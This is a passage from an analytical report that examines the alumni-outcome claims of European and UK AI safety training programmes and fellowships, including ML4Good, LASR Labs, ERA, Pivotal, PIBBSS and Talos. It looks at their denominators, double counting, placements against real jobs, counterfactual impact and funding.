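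Near-miss applicants, who score just below the threshold, are probably similar to the weakest people admitted, so comparing the two groups removes much of the effect of selection. The staff member conceded that employers and fellowships might just be impressed by ARENA's name, in which case attending would help a person's career without making them better at the work. No numbers have been published, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was, or whether a few dozen people near the threshold were enough to establish it.

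In its announcement of the autumn 2026 course, ARENA instead tells applicants that alumni have joined MATS, LASR and Pivotal, become engineers at Apollo Research, UK AISI and METR (which measures what AI models can do), and started their own organisations. It gives no counts or dates. About 175 people have completed ARENA, so looking them all up would be less work than the tracing BlueDot did for its 2022 course.

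None of the reports on the exit surveys gives a city for any of the 22 confirmed posts. There are reasons to expect some participants from abroad to stay in London: the careers talks have come largely from organisations with staff there, such as Apollo and UK AISI, and one ARENA 6.0 participant said the course had opened a door into interpretability research in the UK. But ARENA pays for everyone's journey home, and a participant from India or Argentina would generally need a work visa to come back for a job.

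## ML4Good and the student and national groups on the continent

Entry-level programmes on the continent publish much less about alumni outcomes than ARENA does, though some have more alumni. ML4Good's most informative outcome percentage is from June 2023 and covers 36 people. Student and national groups mostly count attendance or ask members about their plans.

### ML4Good's first 36 participants

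ML4Good began in 2022 as one of several experiments by EffiSciences, a French non-profit, in getting students into AI safety. EffiSciences also taught university courses, ran hackathons and hosted talks. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, June 2023) compared the results after two ML4Good camps in France.

| Activity | People reached | What EffiSciences counted afterwards |
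|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, two camps | 36 | 16 "highly involved" |
| Turing Seminar, three university courses | 40 | 5 looking for further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| Educational hackathons, two | 150 | 3 "highly involved" |
| Introductory talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact |

EffiSciences' figure of 16 out of 36 (44%) is not directly comparable with the 36% BlueDot found for its 2022 course, because BlueDot counted people working on AI safety roughly full-time and EffiSciences used a much looser definition. It defined "highly engaged" only for the total of 43 people across all its programmes, as those who accepted that the problem was serious and were doing something about it. That included internships and policy work, but also studying, writing blog posts or helping to teach a course. Some of the 43 seem to have been the unit's own founders and volunteers, who had a separate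 line in the calculation.

EffiSciences also estimated that the two camps would cause 7.4 full-time equivalents of work on AI safety, or about one for every five participants. This figure is more useful to a funder than the 44%. However, it was the organisers' own forecast of what people would do "in the coming months", and they did not explain how they estimated what would have happened without the camps.

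The camps cost about €900 per participant, or roughly €4,400 per full-time equivalent. By 2025 a camp for 20 people cost about €30,000, which would be about €7,300 per full-time equivalent at the same success rate. Both figures look cheap beside the estimates for AI Safety Camp and BlueDot, but those estimates were for people who had changed career, while a few months of private study could count towards the full-time equivalents here.

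The comparison convinced EffiSciences that ML4Good was its best programme. It probably overstates the camps' effect, because someone willing to spend ten days studying in a country lodge is more committed than someone who turns up to a talk. The camps could also be credited with students whom a one-day training event had already won over, since Dana and colleagues recommended those events as a good filter for ML4Good.

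The available evidence about the months after the first camp is discouraging. In November 2022 EffiSciences set up four self-organised study groups of five people, most of them ML4Good alumni. The groups that met online soon stopped meeting, and some members, though EffiSciences did not count how many, gave up for lack of time and motivation. Students who stayed motivated often could not find a first internship or a place on a research programme. Many of the strongest students on the university course wanted an internship in France but found none related to AI safety, so they had to look abroad or do something else.

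### What ML4Good has published since

Gergő Gaspar, who runs a blog on recruiting people into the field, interviewed one of ML4Good's organisers in 2025. She said participants commit to completing surveys after the camp but do not sign anything. Otherwise, there is "not a lot of follow-up", only occasional meetups at conferences and updates by message. ML4Good therefore probably has newer data than the 2023 count, but it does not use this data in its recruitment texts.

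ML4Good's *Executive Director / Co-Executive Director* (2025), a job advertisement from August of that year, reported 15 camps and more than 300 alumni. The 36 people from 2023 were at most 12% of these alumni. The total includes people from outside Europe, since ML4Good had run a camp in Brazil in 2024. The organisation was also expanding to Singapore and Canada. The new director's duties included evaluating the programme's impact.

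ML4Good has changed its list of alumni destinations several times. In ML4Good's *Governance Curriculum Developer & Lead Instructor* (2025), it named these:

- the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's AI law
- CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety
- SaferAI
- the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group working on catastrophic risks
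- internships at Redwood Research, Timaeus and Mila

In 2026 ML4Good added UK AISI to its list of places where alumni have found work. That spring the list also included the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but the one for the summer camps had the Future of Life Institute instead. The Commission, CeSIA and SaferAI appear on every list, so at least a few alumni have found AI safety work on the continent, though the lists give no numbers.

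CeSIA grew out of the EffiSciences unit that started ML4Good, so alumni who work there have joined the camp's parent organisation. The 2026 lists include MATS among the organisations where alumni have taken roles, but those alumni may be fellows rather than employees.

Participants' accounts also describe more training as the next step. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* reports that many of the other participants went on to apply to MATS or formed teams for hackathons. A project manager who attended a later camp in Lyon left planning to apply for the Talos Fellowship and for governance jobs. Neither account shows how many of these applications succeeded.

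The 2023 share may also be a poor guide to later camps because ML4Good now selects different people. The early camps took mostly students. By 2025 the organisers were also looking for people with work experience, partly because such people are easier to place in jobs. For each round, the organisers received 130 to 150 applications, interviewed about 40 people, mainly about their motivation and plans, and admitted about 20. If a future survey finds more alumni in jobs, some of the increase will be due to this selection.

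ML4Good could also use the interviews to compare near-miss applicants with participants, as ARENA's staff have done. It turns down about 20 people after the interview in each round, so the organisers could look up both groups a year later. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* recommends this kind of comparison, although ML4Good was not among the 17 programmes in its audit.

Open Philanthropy, ML4Good's main known funder, has not published outcomes for it either. It supported the camps in January 2025 and then recommended a further £709,496 over two years. According to the description Good Ventures published, the larger grant is meant to help early-career professionals develop skills in machine learning and alignment. The description has no figures on what earlier participants went on to do.

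### Counts from national and student groups

EffiSciences set up CeSIA in Paris in May 2024. In a funding appeal that year, CeSIA said the team had reached more than 1,000 students and oriented "more than 30 people" towards AI safety careers. An appeal a year earlier had reported 30 people out of 700 students. Either the newer activities led very few people towards such careers, or nobody had updated the figure of 30. Neither appeal reports how many of the 30 had found a job.

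AIS Collab Germany runs weekly discussion groups, mostly online, for people new to AI safety. Its organisers drafted a report on two rounds of the course.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Completed the course | 30 | 38 |
| Projects submitted | fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Survey replies | about 18 | about 8 |
| Planned a career in AI safety | about 25% | about 25% |

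The report gives the last row as a share of participants, but the career data came from the survey. A quarter of 18 replies is four or five people and a quarter of eight is two, so six or seven people are known to have had such plans, about 5% of the 123 who came at least once. The true number could be higher, since most participants did not reply. "Plans" also covered a thesis or an internship. The organisers called their results indicative and recommended another survey after three months, which would have shown whether anyone had acted on these plans.

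The same applies to respondents' estimate of the course's effect. About half of the winter respondents said they would not otherwise have engaged with AI safety, compared with about a quarter in the summer. So few people replied that this is a fall from about nine people to two.

Wache surveyed participants four months after an AI safety retreat. Thirty-six people replied, about 54% of attendees. One had left a job to move into AI safety, and seven had started research collaborations with people they met there. Few career changes would be expected, since a retreat is much shorter than a course and some of these people were evidently doing research already. Even so, the survey shows that the organisers of a small event can get replies from more than half the participants months later.

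AI Safety Hungary appears to have the means to track people, since it advertised for an operations lead who would maintain its database of participants and write impact reports. Groups in the UK do not necessarily measure more. MARS, the Cambridge mentoring scheme, was one of the 17 programmes in the audit, none of which had published a comparison group.

### Why groups lose track of people

A student group has no fixed membership. EffiSciences' weekly meeting in Paris grew from a couple of people to about 15, and anyone calculating the share of members with a given outcome would first have to decide how often someone must attend to count as a member.

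Organisers also move on, often because they are students or volunteers. In 2023 EffiSciences had four employees and about 20 volunteers. ML4Good began as a network of camps organised one at a time by different people, and had only two full-time staff in 2025. One of them, the organiser whom Gaspar interviewed, has since left. Contact details and survey answers from the early camps may well be scattered among people who no longer work there.

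Many groups leave no written account. *AI Safety University Organizing* asked organisers at 11 universities for roughly two pages on their group's aims, structure and activities, and seven delivered. Finding out where former members work takes much longer.

Many members also go on to a better-known programme, which then reports their results as its own.

### One person counted three times

Some programmes on the continent include the same people in their student totals. AI Safety Hungary's eight-week course is part of AI Safety Collab, an international course that grew alongside the German one. CeSIA counts the students of AI Safety Collab and ML4Good, together more than 550 a year, as users of its textbook. A student in Budapest who takes a single course could therefore be in three organisations' totals. CeSIA's figure for AI Safety Collab in the second quarter of 2025 was over 300, which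 matches the 312 people the course accepted that spring, but only 236 of them joined a group.

Outcomes can overlap in the same way. For example, a student in Budapest might take AI Safety Hungary's course, attend an ML4Good camp in France the next year, win a place on the Pivotal fellowship in London and then get a job at UK AISI.

| Programme | Her next step | What she is doing two years later |
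|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Hungary's course | ML4Good | Working at UK AISI |
| ML4Good | Pivotal | Working at UK AISI |
| Pivotal | UK AISI | Working at UK AISI |

If all three programmes look up the same alumna two years later, each can correctly report that she works at UK AISI. If each programme reported ten alumni there, the number of different people could be anywhere from 10 to 30. Each programme's percentage would still be right, because she is an alumna of all three.

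Asking her what she would have done without a given programme would not solve the problem. The course may have introduced her to the subject, the camp may have persuaded her to apply for fellowships, and the fellowship may have got her the job interview. She could truthfully tell each programme that she would not be at UK AISI without it. Such sequences are not rare even at the fellowship stage. Clay found in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that more than 10% of fellows later did another fellowship.

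Her move from Hungary to the UK is easy to miss. Pivotal would meet her in London and see her take a job there, so unless it had recorded her earlier address, she would appear not to have moved. The Budapest group would know where she started, but it is the programme most likely to have lost touch with her.

Unusually, AI Safety Collab has published where its participants lived. Of 234 people in its 2025 intake, 32 were in London, 15 in Paris and 12 in Berlin.

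## Research fellowships at LASR Labs, ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS

Four research fellowships that now run in England publish different kinds of information about their alumni, and none appears to have published the outcomes of a complete cohort. LASR Labs gives a percentage, ERA lists alumni with their employers, Pivotal lists employers without naming the alumni, and PIBBSS describes what particular fellows did next. Fellowships might be expected to publish better figures than student groups do, because they mostly take people who are close to being hired and their cohorts are small enough for organisers to keep in touch with everyone.

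### The 90% figure at LASR Labs

In its autumn 2025 call for applications, LASR Labs said that 90% of alumni from previous cohorts had gone on to work in AI safety or security. It gave the same figure in spring 2026 and in the call that closed in September 2026.

LASR named four employers in all three calls: UK AISI, Apollo Research, OpenAI's team for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). In the latest call it added Geodesic Research and the "EU AI Act office", presumably the European AI Office. It gave no numbers for any of them.

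LASR does not say how many alumni the 90% covers, when it counted them or what it counts as work in AI safety. At least one more cohort finished between the first call and the third, so either a similar share of its members went into AI safety or LASR reused the old figure. "Gone on to work" could also include someone who spent six months at a safety organisation and then left the field.

Doctoral students could make a large difference to the 90% figure. LASR adds that many alumni have kept working with their supervisors or are doing AI safety research in their PhD programmes. In 2025 the wording was "many more", which suggests a group on top of the 90%. But that group could be at most 10% of alumni, so the 90% probably includes most of these people. If, out of ten alumni, five had jobs, two were finishing a paper with their supervisor, two had returned to their PhDs and one had left the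 field, LASR could correctly report 90% even though only half had been hired.

Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of £230,010 to LASR, says the programme aims to help people move into full-time careers in AI safety. By that standard, a doctoral student who returns to the same university after 13 weeks has not yet made the move, however good their research is.

A high figure is still believable because LASR's participants are already close to being hired when they arrive. But nobody outside LASR can check the exact number, and the audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* also criticises it.

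### Sorting ERA's 27 alumni

ERA runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge on AI safety and governance that pays £10,000, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows so far and lists 27 of them with their employers. The table sorts these 27 by their employer's main base, which may not be where they live.

| Employer's main base | Employers | Alumni listed |
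|---|---|---|
| London | UK AISI (3), Apollo Research, Conjecture | 5 |
| Probably London | Centre for the Governance of AI (4) | 4 |
| Bay Area | Center for AI Safety, Constellation, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 3 |
| Elsewhere in North America | Center for Strategic and International Studies (Washington), Harvard University, Mila (Montreal) | 3 |
| No single clear base | RAND (2), Institute for Law & AI (2), Coefficient Giving, Entrepreneur First, Future of Life Institute, Inference Magazine, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rethink Priorities, Timaeus, US AI Safety Institute | 12 |

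The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has its own row because it runs programmes in two cities. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes a three-month fellowship in London, and *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* presents the work of a group in Washington. Some of the four ERA alumni at GovAI may be fellows rather than permanent staff, since a fair number of ERA alumni go on to a second fellowship.

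Between five and nine of the 27 therefore work for an employer in London, and at least three work for one in the Bay Area. These shares, 19–33% and at least 11%, apply only to the people on the list. ERA introduces them as alumni who are actively working to reduce risks from frontier AI, so the list doesn't show how many of its other alumni stayed in the field.

If every entry on the list is current, at least 27 of roughly 200 fellows, or about 13%, work on AI safety. The true share is probably much higher, because ERA says it lists only some of the alumni who do such work.

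The selection can also distort the mix of employers, because organisers who want to impress applicants have a reason to choose people at well-known institutes. Only one of the 27 works for a university, not counting Mila, a research institute with close university ties. Yet one 2024 fellow says in a testimonial on the same page that ERA helped them focus their PhD on AI safety. Someone who took the list as a sample would conclude that ERA's alumni hardly ever enter academia, but doctoral students may be underrepresented because they make less striking entries.

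The total of 200 is also hard to use because ERA did not always specialise in AI. Its earlier summer fellowship was for junior researchers interested in existential risk generally, including nuclear risk. In explaining its decision to narrow the programme, ERA noted that four of the six alumni it had profiled were still doing AI safety projects, but added that this was weak evidence about fellows from other fields. If all 200 were the denominator, a nuclear policy researcher who stayed in nuclear policy would count as having left AI safety despite never having entered it.

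### How a showcase ages

ERA's page gives two employers for one alumna. ERA lists her at GovAI in the list of 27, but at Microsoft, working on AI governance, in a longer profile higher up. In September 2025 the profile also had her at GovAI, so ERA has since updated the profile but not the list. The correct number of alumni at GovAI is probably three.

The reverse happened to another fellow, who in the 2025 version worked at the Transformative Futures Institute and said it was "highly likely that I would not be working in my current position" without the fellowship. ERA now lists the fellow at GovAI with the same testimonial. A reader would naturally take "current position" to mean the GovAI job, which the fellow had not yet started when they made the remark.

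Other entries also seem to date from different times. ERA lists someone at the US AI Safety Institute, which the US government renamed in June 2025, and someone else at Coefficient Giving, a name the funder adopted later that year. Organisers usually have no reason to revisit an entry until the person tells them about a new job, and people who leave the field may be the least likely to do that.

Even so, ERA's list is easier to check than LASR's 90% figure because it names people and employers. An outsider can look up all 27 people in an afternoon and count how many entries are still correct. ERA said in 2023 that an earlier set of alumni profiles was not intended to prove the programme's impact. It was then evaluating its impact in-house and said it might publish the results, but it does not appear to have done so.

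### Pivotal, from Switzerland to London

Pivotal began as the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI). Pivotal Research (2024) announced the new name together with its fourth fellowship, which ran in London in July and August 2024. Later fellowships have also taken place in London, at LISA, and have lasted nine weeks. The next one, which starts in January 2027, will last 15 weeks.

In its call for summer 2026, Pivotal Research counted 129 alumni across seven cohorts. The fourth cohort was in summer 2024, so the 129 must include three cohorts from before the name change, whose members may not have spent any time in London. The 2024 fellowship also accepted projects on biosecurity, so some alumni may never have worked on AI.

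Pivotal reports three kinds of outcome for these alumni:

- jobs or other positions at UK AISI, GovAI, SaferAI, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the AI Futures Project, Timaeus, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and places on Anthropic's fellowship
- new organisations, namely PRISM Evals, Catalyze Impact and Moirai
- PhDs at Oxford, Stanford, EPFL in Lausanne and Max Planck

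Pivotal gives a total of 129 people, but not how many work at each employer or what share work in AI safety. It lists PhDs separately instead of counting them in a success rate. It describes the number of founders as "a handful", which may mean slightly more than three, but even five would be only 4% of the total.

Pivotal's percentages are for fellowship extensions, which can give strong projects up to six months of further funding, mentoring and office space. Tobias H, who posts Pivotal's announcements, wrote in late 2025 that about 70% of recent fellows had continued on funded extensions. Pivotal's 2026 call gave an acceptance rate of about 90% for extensions in the latest cohort, presumably meaning 90% of those who applied. These figures are compatible. For example, if 20 of 25 fellows applied and 18 succeeded, 90% of applicants and 72% of the cohort would have an extension.

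An extension continues the programme, much like the think tank placements that Talos pays for. Three months after the nine weeks end, most members of a cohort might be doing AI safety research, but largely with Pivotal's support. A follow-up should wait at least a year, because it won't be clear whether anyone else would pay for that work until the extensions run out.

Pivotal accepts around 3% of applicants and has about 25 fellows at a time, which implies roughly 800 applications per round. That would give it plenty of near-miss applicants to compare with its fellows, but it has not published such a comparison. It publishes satisfaction scores, including 8.8 out of 10 for quality, though it warns that they are easy to game and don't measure the impact of the research.

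### PIBBSS and the researchers who stay in academia

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but has kept the old name for its fellowship. Fellows spend three months applying what they know to AI safety. Most are doctoral students, postdocs or faculty from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and physics.

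PIBBSS, like Pivotal, moved to London from continental Europe. Its first fellows, in 2022, could work from an office in Prague. Nora and Dusan (2024), who organised the 2023 fellowship, describe a six-week residency there for all 18 fellows. The programme moved to LISA in London in 2024, and the PrincInt call for 2026 again lists London as the location.

A programme that recruits outsiders can more easily argue that it changed their careers. PIBBSS believed it had made a significant difference to 12 of its 20 fellows in 2022 (60%), because many of them had known little or nothing about the risks of AI beforehand. The figure was 8% for AI Safety Camp and at most 6% for BlueDot's 2022 course. Part of the gap could be real, since a neuroscientist who had never considered AI safety would probably not have entered the field without the programme.

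The definition probably explains most of the gap, because PIBBSS also counted fellows who had changed their research direction or become active in building the field. The organisers made the judgement themselves, within about a year, and conceded that it was largely too early to tell whether fellows from such varied disciplines would stay committed.

Nora and Dusan report better results for the 2023 cohort but give no figure. Some fellows joined safety organisations such as Apart, some taught university courses on AI safety, and some became PIBBSS research affiliates. Alumni of the programme had also gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and academic posts involving relevant research.

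Judging outcomes by employer can miss academics who move into AI safety without leaving their universities. In a funding appeal, PIBBSS presents four senior researchers whom it helped move into the field, two of them fellows and two longer-term affiliates. Only one had left university research, to found the organisation Simplex. The others were still academics: a law professor in New York, a mathematics professor in Toronto and a lecturer at Sussex. The mathematician had turned to the theory of how neural networks learn and hoped to supervise students in it. His employer and job title were the same before and after the fellowship, so someone searching LinkedIn profiles could easily conclude that it had no effect on him.

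A university post is equally weak evidence that someone has continued in the field. After its first fellowship, PIBBSS found that academic obligations could reduce the time fellows gave to their projects and influence which topics they chose, and it planned to be more careful about admitting people with such conflicts. These pressures are presumably stronger once fellows return to their own departments. For fellows in academia, publications and supervised theses are better evidence than a job title.

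Only some of these academics work in Europe. One 2024 fellow is now a postdoc at Oxford and the Sussex lecturer is also in the UK, but the other named examples include professors in New York, Toronto and North Carolina. As with ERA's 27, the organisers chose whom to present, so these examples don't show the overall split between continents.

An unofficial copy of the PrincInt home page from February 2026 gives a larger total of 73 alumni "placed in government, AI safety labs, and universities". PIBBSS had supported about 50 fellows by the end of 2024 and takes around 20 a year, so close to 73 would have completed the fellowship by February 2026. Either nearly all of them have been placed, or the total includes affiliates and participants in other programmes. It may also include professors who already had their university posts when they joined.

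### The claims side by side

| Programme | Claim | Denominator | Date | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni | Alumni of previous cohorts, number not given | In calls from autumn 2025 to September 2026; date of count not given | Went on to work in AI safety or security; PhD research may or may not count |
| ERA | 27 alumni listed with employers | None for a share; more than 200 fellows in total | Undated, with entries of different ages | Actively working to reduce risks from frontier AI |
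| Pivotal Research | Employers, three new organisations and four places where alumni started PhDs | None for a share; 129 alumni in total | Spring 2026 | None given |
| Pivotal Research | About 70% continued on extensions | Recent fellows, number not given | Late 2025 | Received funding to continue after the fellowship |
| PIBBSS | Significant difference to 12 fellows | All 20 fellows in 2022 | Within about a year of the fellowship | Organisers' judgement, including changes of research direction |
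| PrincInt | 73 alumni placed | Not given | February 2026 | A place in government, an AI safety lab or a university |

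## The Talos Fellowship and jobs in European AI policy

The Talos Fellowship trains people for jobs in European AI policy, so its figures should measure how many alumni stay in that field more directly than other fellowships' figures do. In a funding appeal from November 2025, Talos Network reported that 58 of its 83 alumni since 2022 (70%) had moved into roles that directly contribute to advanced AI policy and safety. Talos gives both the count and the total, which LASR Labs does not do for its 90% figure. But Talos does not explain how it found out what alumni were doing, or say whether placements it pays for count as roles.

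### From the EU Tech Policy Fellowship to Talos

Training for Good, a charity that came out of the Charity Entrepreneurship incubator in 2021, started the programme in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. The fellowship offered EU citizens a six-week online study group and a week of training in Brussels. Fellows then took one of two tracks. Some spent about three months at a host such as the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, on a stipend of €1,250 to €1,750 a month. The others had a month of coaching, also with a stipend, while they applied for jobs at the European Commission, in party politics or elsewhere in policy.

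The first cohort had 12 fellows. In an update after the Brussels week, Training for Good reported that six were on placements (seven elsewhere in the update), four had received help with applications, and two were using what they had learned for different goals, one of them alongside a PhD at Stanford. Training for Good had tried about seven programmes in its first year and closed all the others, largely because it thought these placements were the most promising thing it had done.

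The placements then became longer and better paid. Training for Good's *Apply now for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023* offered about five months at a host and up to €2,250 a month. Conrad explains in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that the organisation later split into Talos Network, which kept the policy fellowship, and Tarbell, which took over a similar one for journalists.

Fellows now take an eight-week online course on AI risks, EU digital law and the competition between major powers, during which each writes a policy brief. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams describes the week in Brussels that follows, with workshops on how EU policy is made and talks by people from the European AI Office. Talos Network scheduled the spring 2026 cohort's online course for January to March and its placements for April to October.

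A host may interview fellows before accepting them. If no host accepts a fellow who wanted a placement, Talos moves that person to a training track with only the course and the Brussels week.

The first two editions accepted only EU citizens. By spring 2026 Talos Network had relaxed this to a strong preference, explaining that many of the most important roles in EU institutions are open only to EU citizens. Selecting for EU citizenship probably helps a lot to keep alumni in European policy, because EU citizens can take those jobs and work in Brussels without a visa. It also weakens the case that Talos keeps them there, since someone with an EU passport who applies to a fellowship on EU policy was quite likely to look for work in Europe anyway.

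### Who the 83 alumni are

Talos reports on 83 alumni but, in the same appeal, describes its alumni network as having more than 100 professionals. The latest cohort probably accounts for the difference. In his earlier appeal, for the 2025 budget, Conrad counted 66 graduates and expected 35 to 40 more from the next two cohorts. One cohort of 17 would bring the total to 83, and a second of about the same size would take it past 100.

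If so, the 83 are everyone who had finished by about mid-2025, and Talos left out the fellows who started placements that autumn. That would be reasonable, since those fellows had barely begun. Centre for Future Generations, one of the hosts, welcomed three of them in October 2025, a month before the appeal. Including them in the denominator but not the numerator would lower the rate to 58% or less, even though their outcomes weren't yet known.

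The 83 would still include some people whose outcomes were counted very soon after their placements ended. If the spring 2025 cohort followed the same calendar as the 2026 cohort, its placements ended around October, so its fellows could have been in new jobs for a few weeks at most when Talos published the 70% figure.

### Placements and ordinary jobs

A placement looks much like a job to outsiders. The fellow works full-time on AI policy at a think tank, sometimes writes papers under its name, and appears on its website. The Centre for Future Generations lists one former placement fellow among its AI researchers and notes that this person joined as a Talos Fellow. The entry doesn't show whether Talos or the think tank now pays the salary.

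Talos doesn't say whether it counted such people among the 58, and the 2025 appeal gives only a single total. *Training for Good*, the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship's page on Talos's predecessor, separates placements from jobs. It lists 13 fellows placed at think tanks as an achievement and forecasts that four to eight people would move into full-time AI governance roles in 2023.

The difference could be large. Conrad mentions 17 existing think tank placements. If ten of the 58 were on a placement or had only just finished one, the share with a job someone else pays for would fall to 48 out of 83, or 58%. If 17 were, it would fall to 49%.

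One of Talos's own targets also suggests that 70% is a broad count. Conrad wanted Talos to have trained more than 400 people by 2030 and moved more than 200, about half, into AI policy careers. The target may have been cautious, but a six-month post could also count as a "role" without counting as a "career". *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that none of the 17 programmes in the audit, including Talos, had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began, so Talos had some freedom in deciding what to count.

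Some of the 58 may also have taken another fellowship instead of a job. Clay found this pattern across a group of programmes that included Talos.

Placements still have some value as outcomes. Talos says several partner organisations have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022 and consider the fellowship their best channel for full-time recruits, and Conrad says many placements turn into full-time roles. If Talos published the number that did, it would settle most of the question, because it would show how many hosts were willing to pay for a fellow once the free months ended.

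### Think tanks, institutions and cities

Talos says its fellows work at the European AI Office, UK AISI, the OECD, CEPS, RAND Europe, national parliaments and more than a dozen think tanks, but it doesn't say how many work at each. According to the incubator's page, some early fellows advised members of the European Parliament on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and one co-founded a think tank that works with the UN.

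Think tanks probably employ the most alumni, because nearly all the placement hosts are think tanks or similar non-profits, and hosts get to know the fellows. The number in EU institutions is likely to be small, if only because there are few relevant posts. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. For an employer this small, a count of alumni is more informative than a share of alumni. Four Talos alumni in that unit would be only 7% of the 58 but nearly a tenth of the Commission's AI safety staff.

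The 70% can include people working outside Brussels, and even outside the EU. Most placements are in Brussels, but the hosts also include the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, the OECD in Paris, Interface in Berlin and the Simon Institute in Geneva. An EU citizen who moves from Brussels to UK AISI is still in European policy as the term is used here, though a Brussels official who wants people to enforce the AI Act would see the move as a loss. Talos's definition refers to AI policy and safety but not to Europe, so someone who joined a think tank in Washington could also count.

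An outsider could work out much of this, since the Centre for Future Generations links to a page showing the full alumni network. Finding out who pays each salary would be harder, because public profiles rarely show it.

### The 80,000 Hours survey

Talos told donors that a survey had "independently validated" its success by ranking it the second most important source of AI policy talent in the world. The survey, by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is favourable to Talos, but less so than Talos claimed.

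80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports on answers from 38 people who run organisations working on AI safety. It does not give the number of organisations, which could be lower than 38 if some sent more than one reply. Respondents were asked, among other things, how people could acquire the skills to get a job. A few programmes came up more than once, and 80,000 Hours lists them in order:

1. BlueDot's courses
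2. The Talos Fellowship
3. MATS
4. GovAI's fellowships
5. ERA
6. Pivotal

Talos came second on a list of recommended training for AI safety jobs in general, not policy jobs specifically. MATS, just below it, mainly trains technical researchers. Respondents did not have to say where their own recruits came from. 80,000 Hours also does not report how many people named each programme. With 38 respondents and open answers, second place might mean three mentions or ten.

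The survey also can't confirm the figure of 58 out of 83, because it did not look at what Talos alumni do. It does show that several people who hire in the field think well of the fellowship. This is useful evidence because employers see the alumni at work and have less reason than Talos to exaggerate.

Two other answers are more favourable to Talos than the ranking is. Respondents found it hard to hire people with policy experience, and hard to hire European citizens who know about AI safety. Talos tries to produce people who meet both needs. According to 80,000 Hours, one to three years of policy experience is usually enough to be useful, and a six-month placement would provide half of the first year.

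### The person who would have been hired instead

Talos ended its appeal with a list of uncertainties, such as whether placements in government do more good than those in think tanks. A commenter replied that the list left out the biggest question, which was whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe than the people who would otherwise have got their jobs. No answer from Talos appears below the comment.

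The commenter was asking about the runner-up for the job, which is a harder question than the usual one about what the fellow would have done without the programme. Suppose a fellow who would have become a management consultant instead wins a post at the AI Office. Talos changed that fellow's career, but the AI Office would have filled the post anyway. If the runner-up was nearly as good and cared about the same risks, the office's work has hardly changed. Conrad addresses only the usual question when he writes that many fellows who got full-time roles might otherwise not have entered the field.

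How much this matters depends on the job. The objection is fairly weak during a placement, since the host gets an extra person it may not have been able to afford. It gets stronger once the host hires the fellow with its own money, and is strongest for government posts with a fixed number of vacancies and many applicants. But if European citizens who know about AI safety are as scarce as the survey suggests, the runner-up may often be a capable generalist who has never thought about severe risks. Whether that leads to worse AI policy is partly a matter of opinion, and Talos, which selects and teaches people with a particular view of those risks, obviously believes it does.

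Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and trains about 50 people a year, which is about €50,000 each. If 70% of them get a role, each role costs roughly €71,000. This is somewhat too high for the fellowship alone, because the budget also covers a new programme for people with at least ten years' experience. If half of those roles made no difference, either because the fellow would have found one anyway or because someone equally good would have filled it, the cost of each role that did make a difference would double to about €143,000.

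Training for Good planned to examine at least part of this through an external review in the second half of 2023, partly to guard against its own motivated reasoning, and said it would publish as much as possible. Charity Entrepreneurship later gave October 2023 as the date for estimating the fellowship's counterfactual effect on careers. No such review seems to have appeared. It would not have addressed the replacement problem either, because the plan was to compare each fellow's career with what that career would have been without the programme.

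Talos claims that placements significantly increase a fellow's chances of getting a good policy job. But it gives placements to the fellows it rates highest, and hosts then choose among those, so placed fellows should do better than the rest even if the placement adds nothing. It would be fairer to compare them with fellows who reached a host's interview but did not get the placement, similar to the near-miss comparison that ARENA's staff tried.

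### American money and government posts

Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* records a grant of $662,378, and Good Ventures lists two more totalling $1,493,840.

Talos Network says this dependence limits where it can send people. Government bodies and think tanks can be wary of outside staff paid from abroad, and some have rules against accepting anyone funded entirely by a single American donor. Talos therefore asked for €200,000 from other sources for placements in European government institutions, which would pay for ten six-month junior placements at €20,000 each.

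Talos admits that its evidence for this problem is early and that the source of funding does not decide every case. But the concern is plausible. A ministry drafting rules for American AI companies could face awkward questions if an American foundation were paying one of the drafters, even if that foundation wanted stricter rules. Money from a European donor with strong views on AI might raise some of the same questions.

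If Talos is right, its funding has helped determine where its alumni work. Fellows have mostly gone to think tanks partly because think tanks could take them, and those whose hosts later hired them stayed. A low number of alumni in government would then be weak evidence that fellows prefer think tanks or that governments do not want fellows.

Talos has been slow to diversify its funding. Conrad's earlier appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund raised nothing there. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $129,000 grant for the fellowship (*Talos Network*, 2026). The institute, which is also American, campaigns for stricter AI regulation and hosts Talos fellows.

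## A LinkedIn dataset of 647 fellowship alumni

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay's review of LinkedIn profiles, covers several programmes using the same method, unlike the fellowships' own figures. Its two main results are a rough estimate that 80% of alumni work in AI safety and a more reliable count of how many did a second fellowship.

### Whose profiles Clay found

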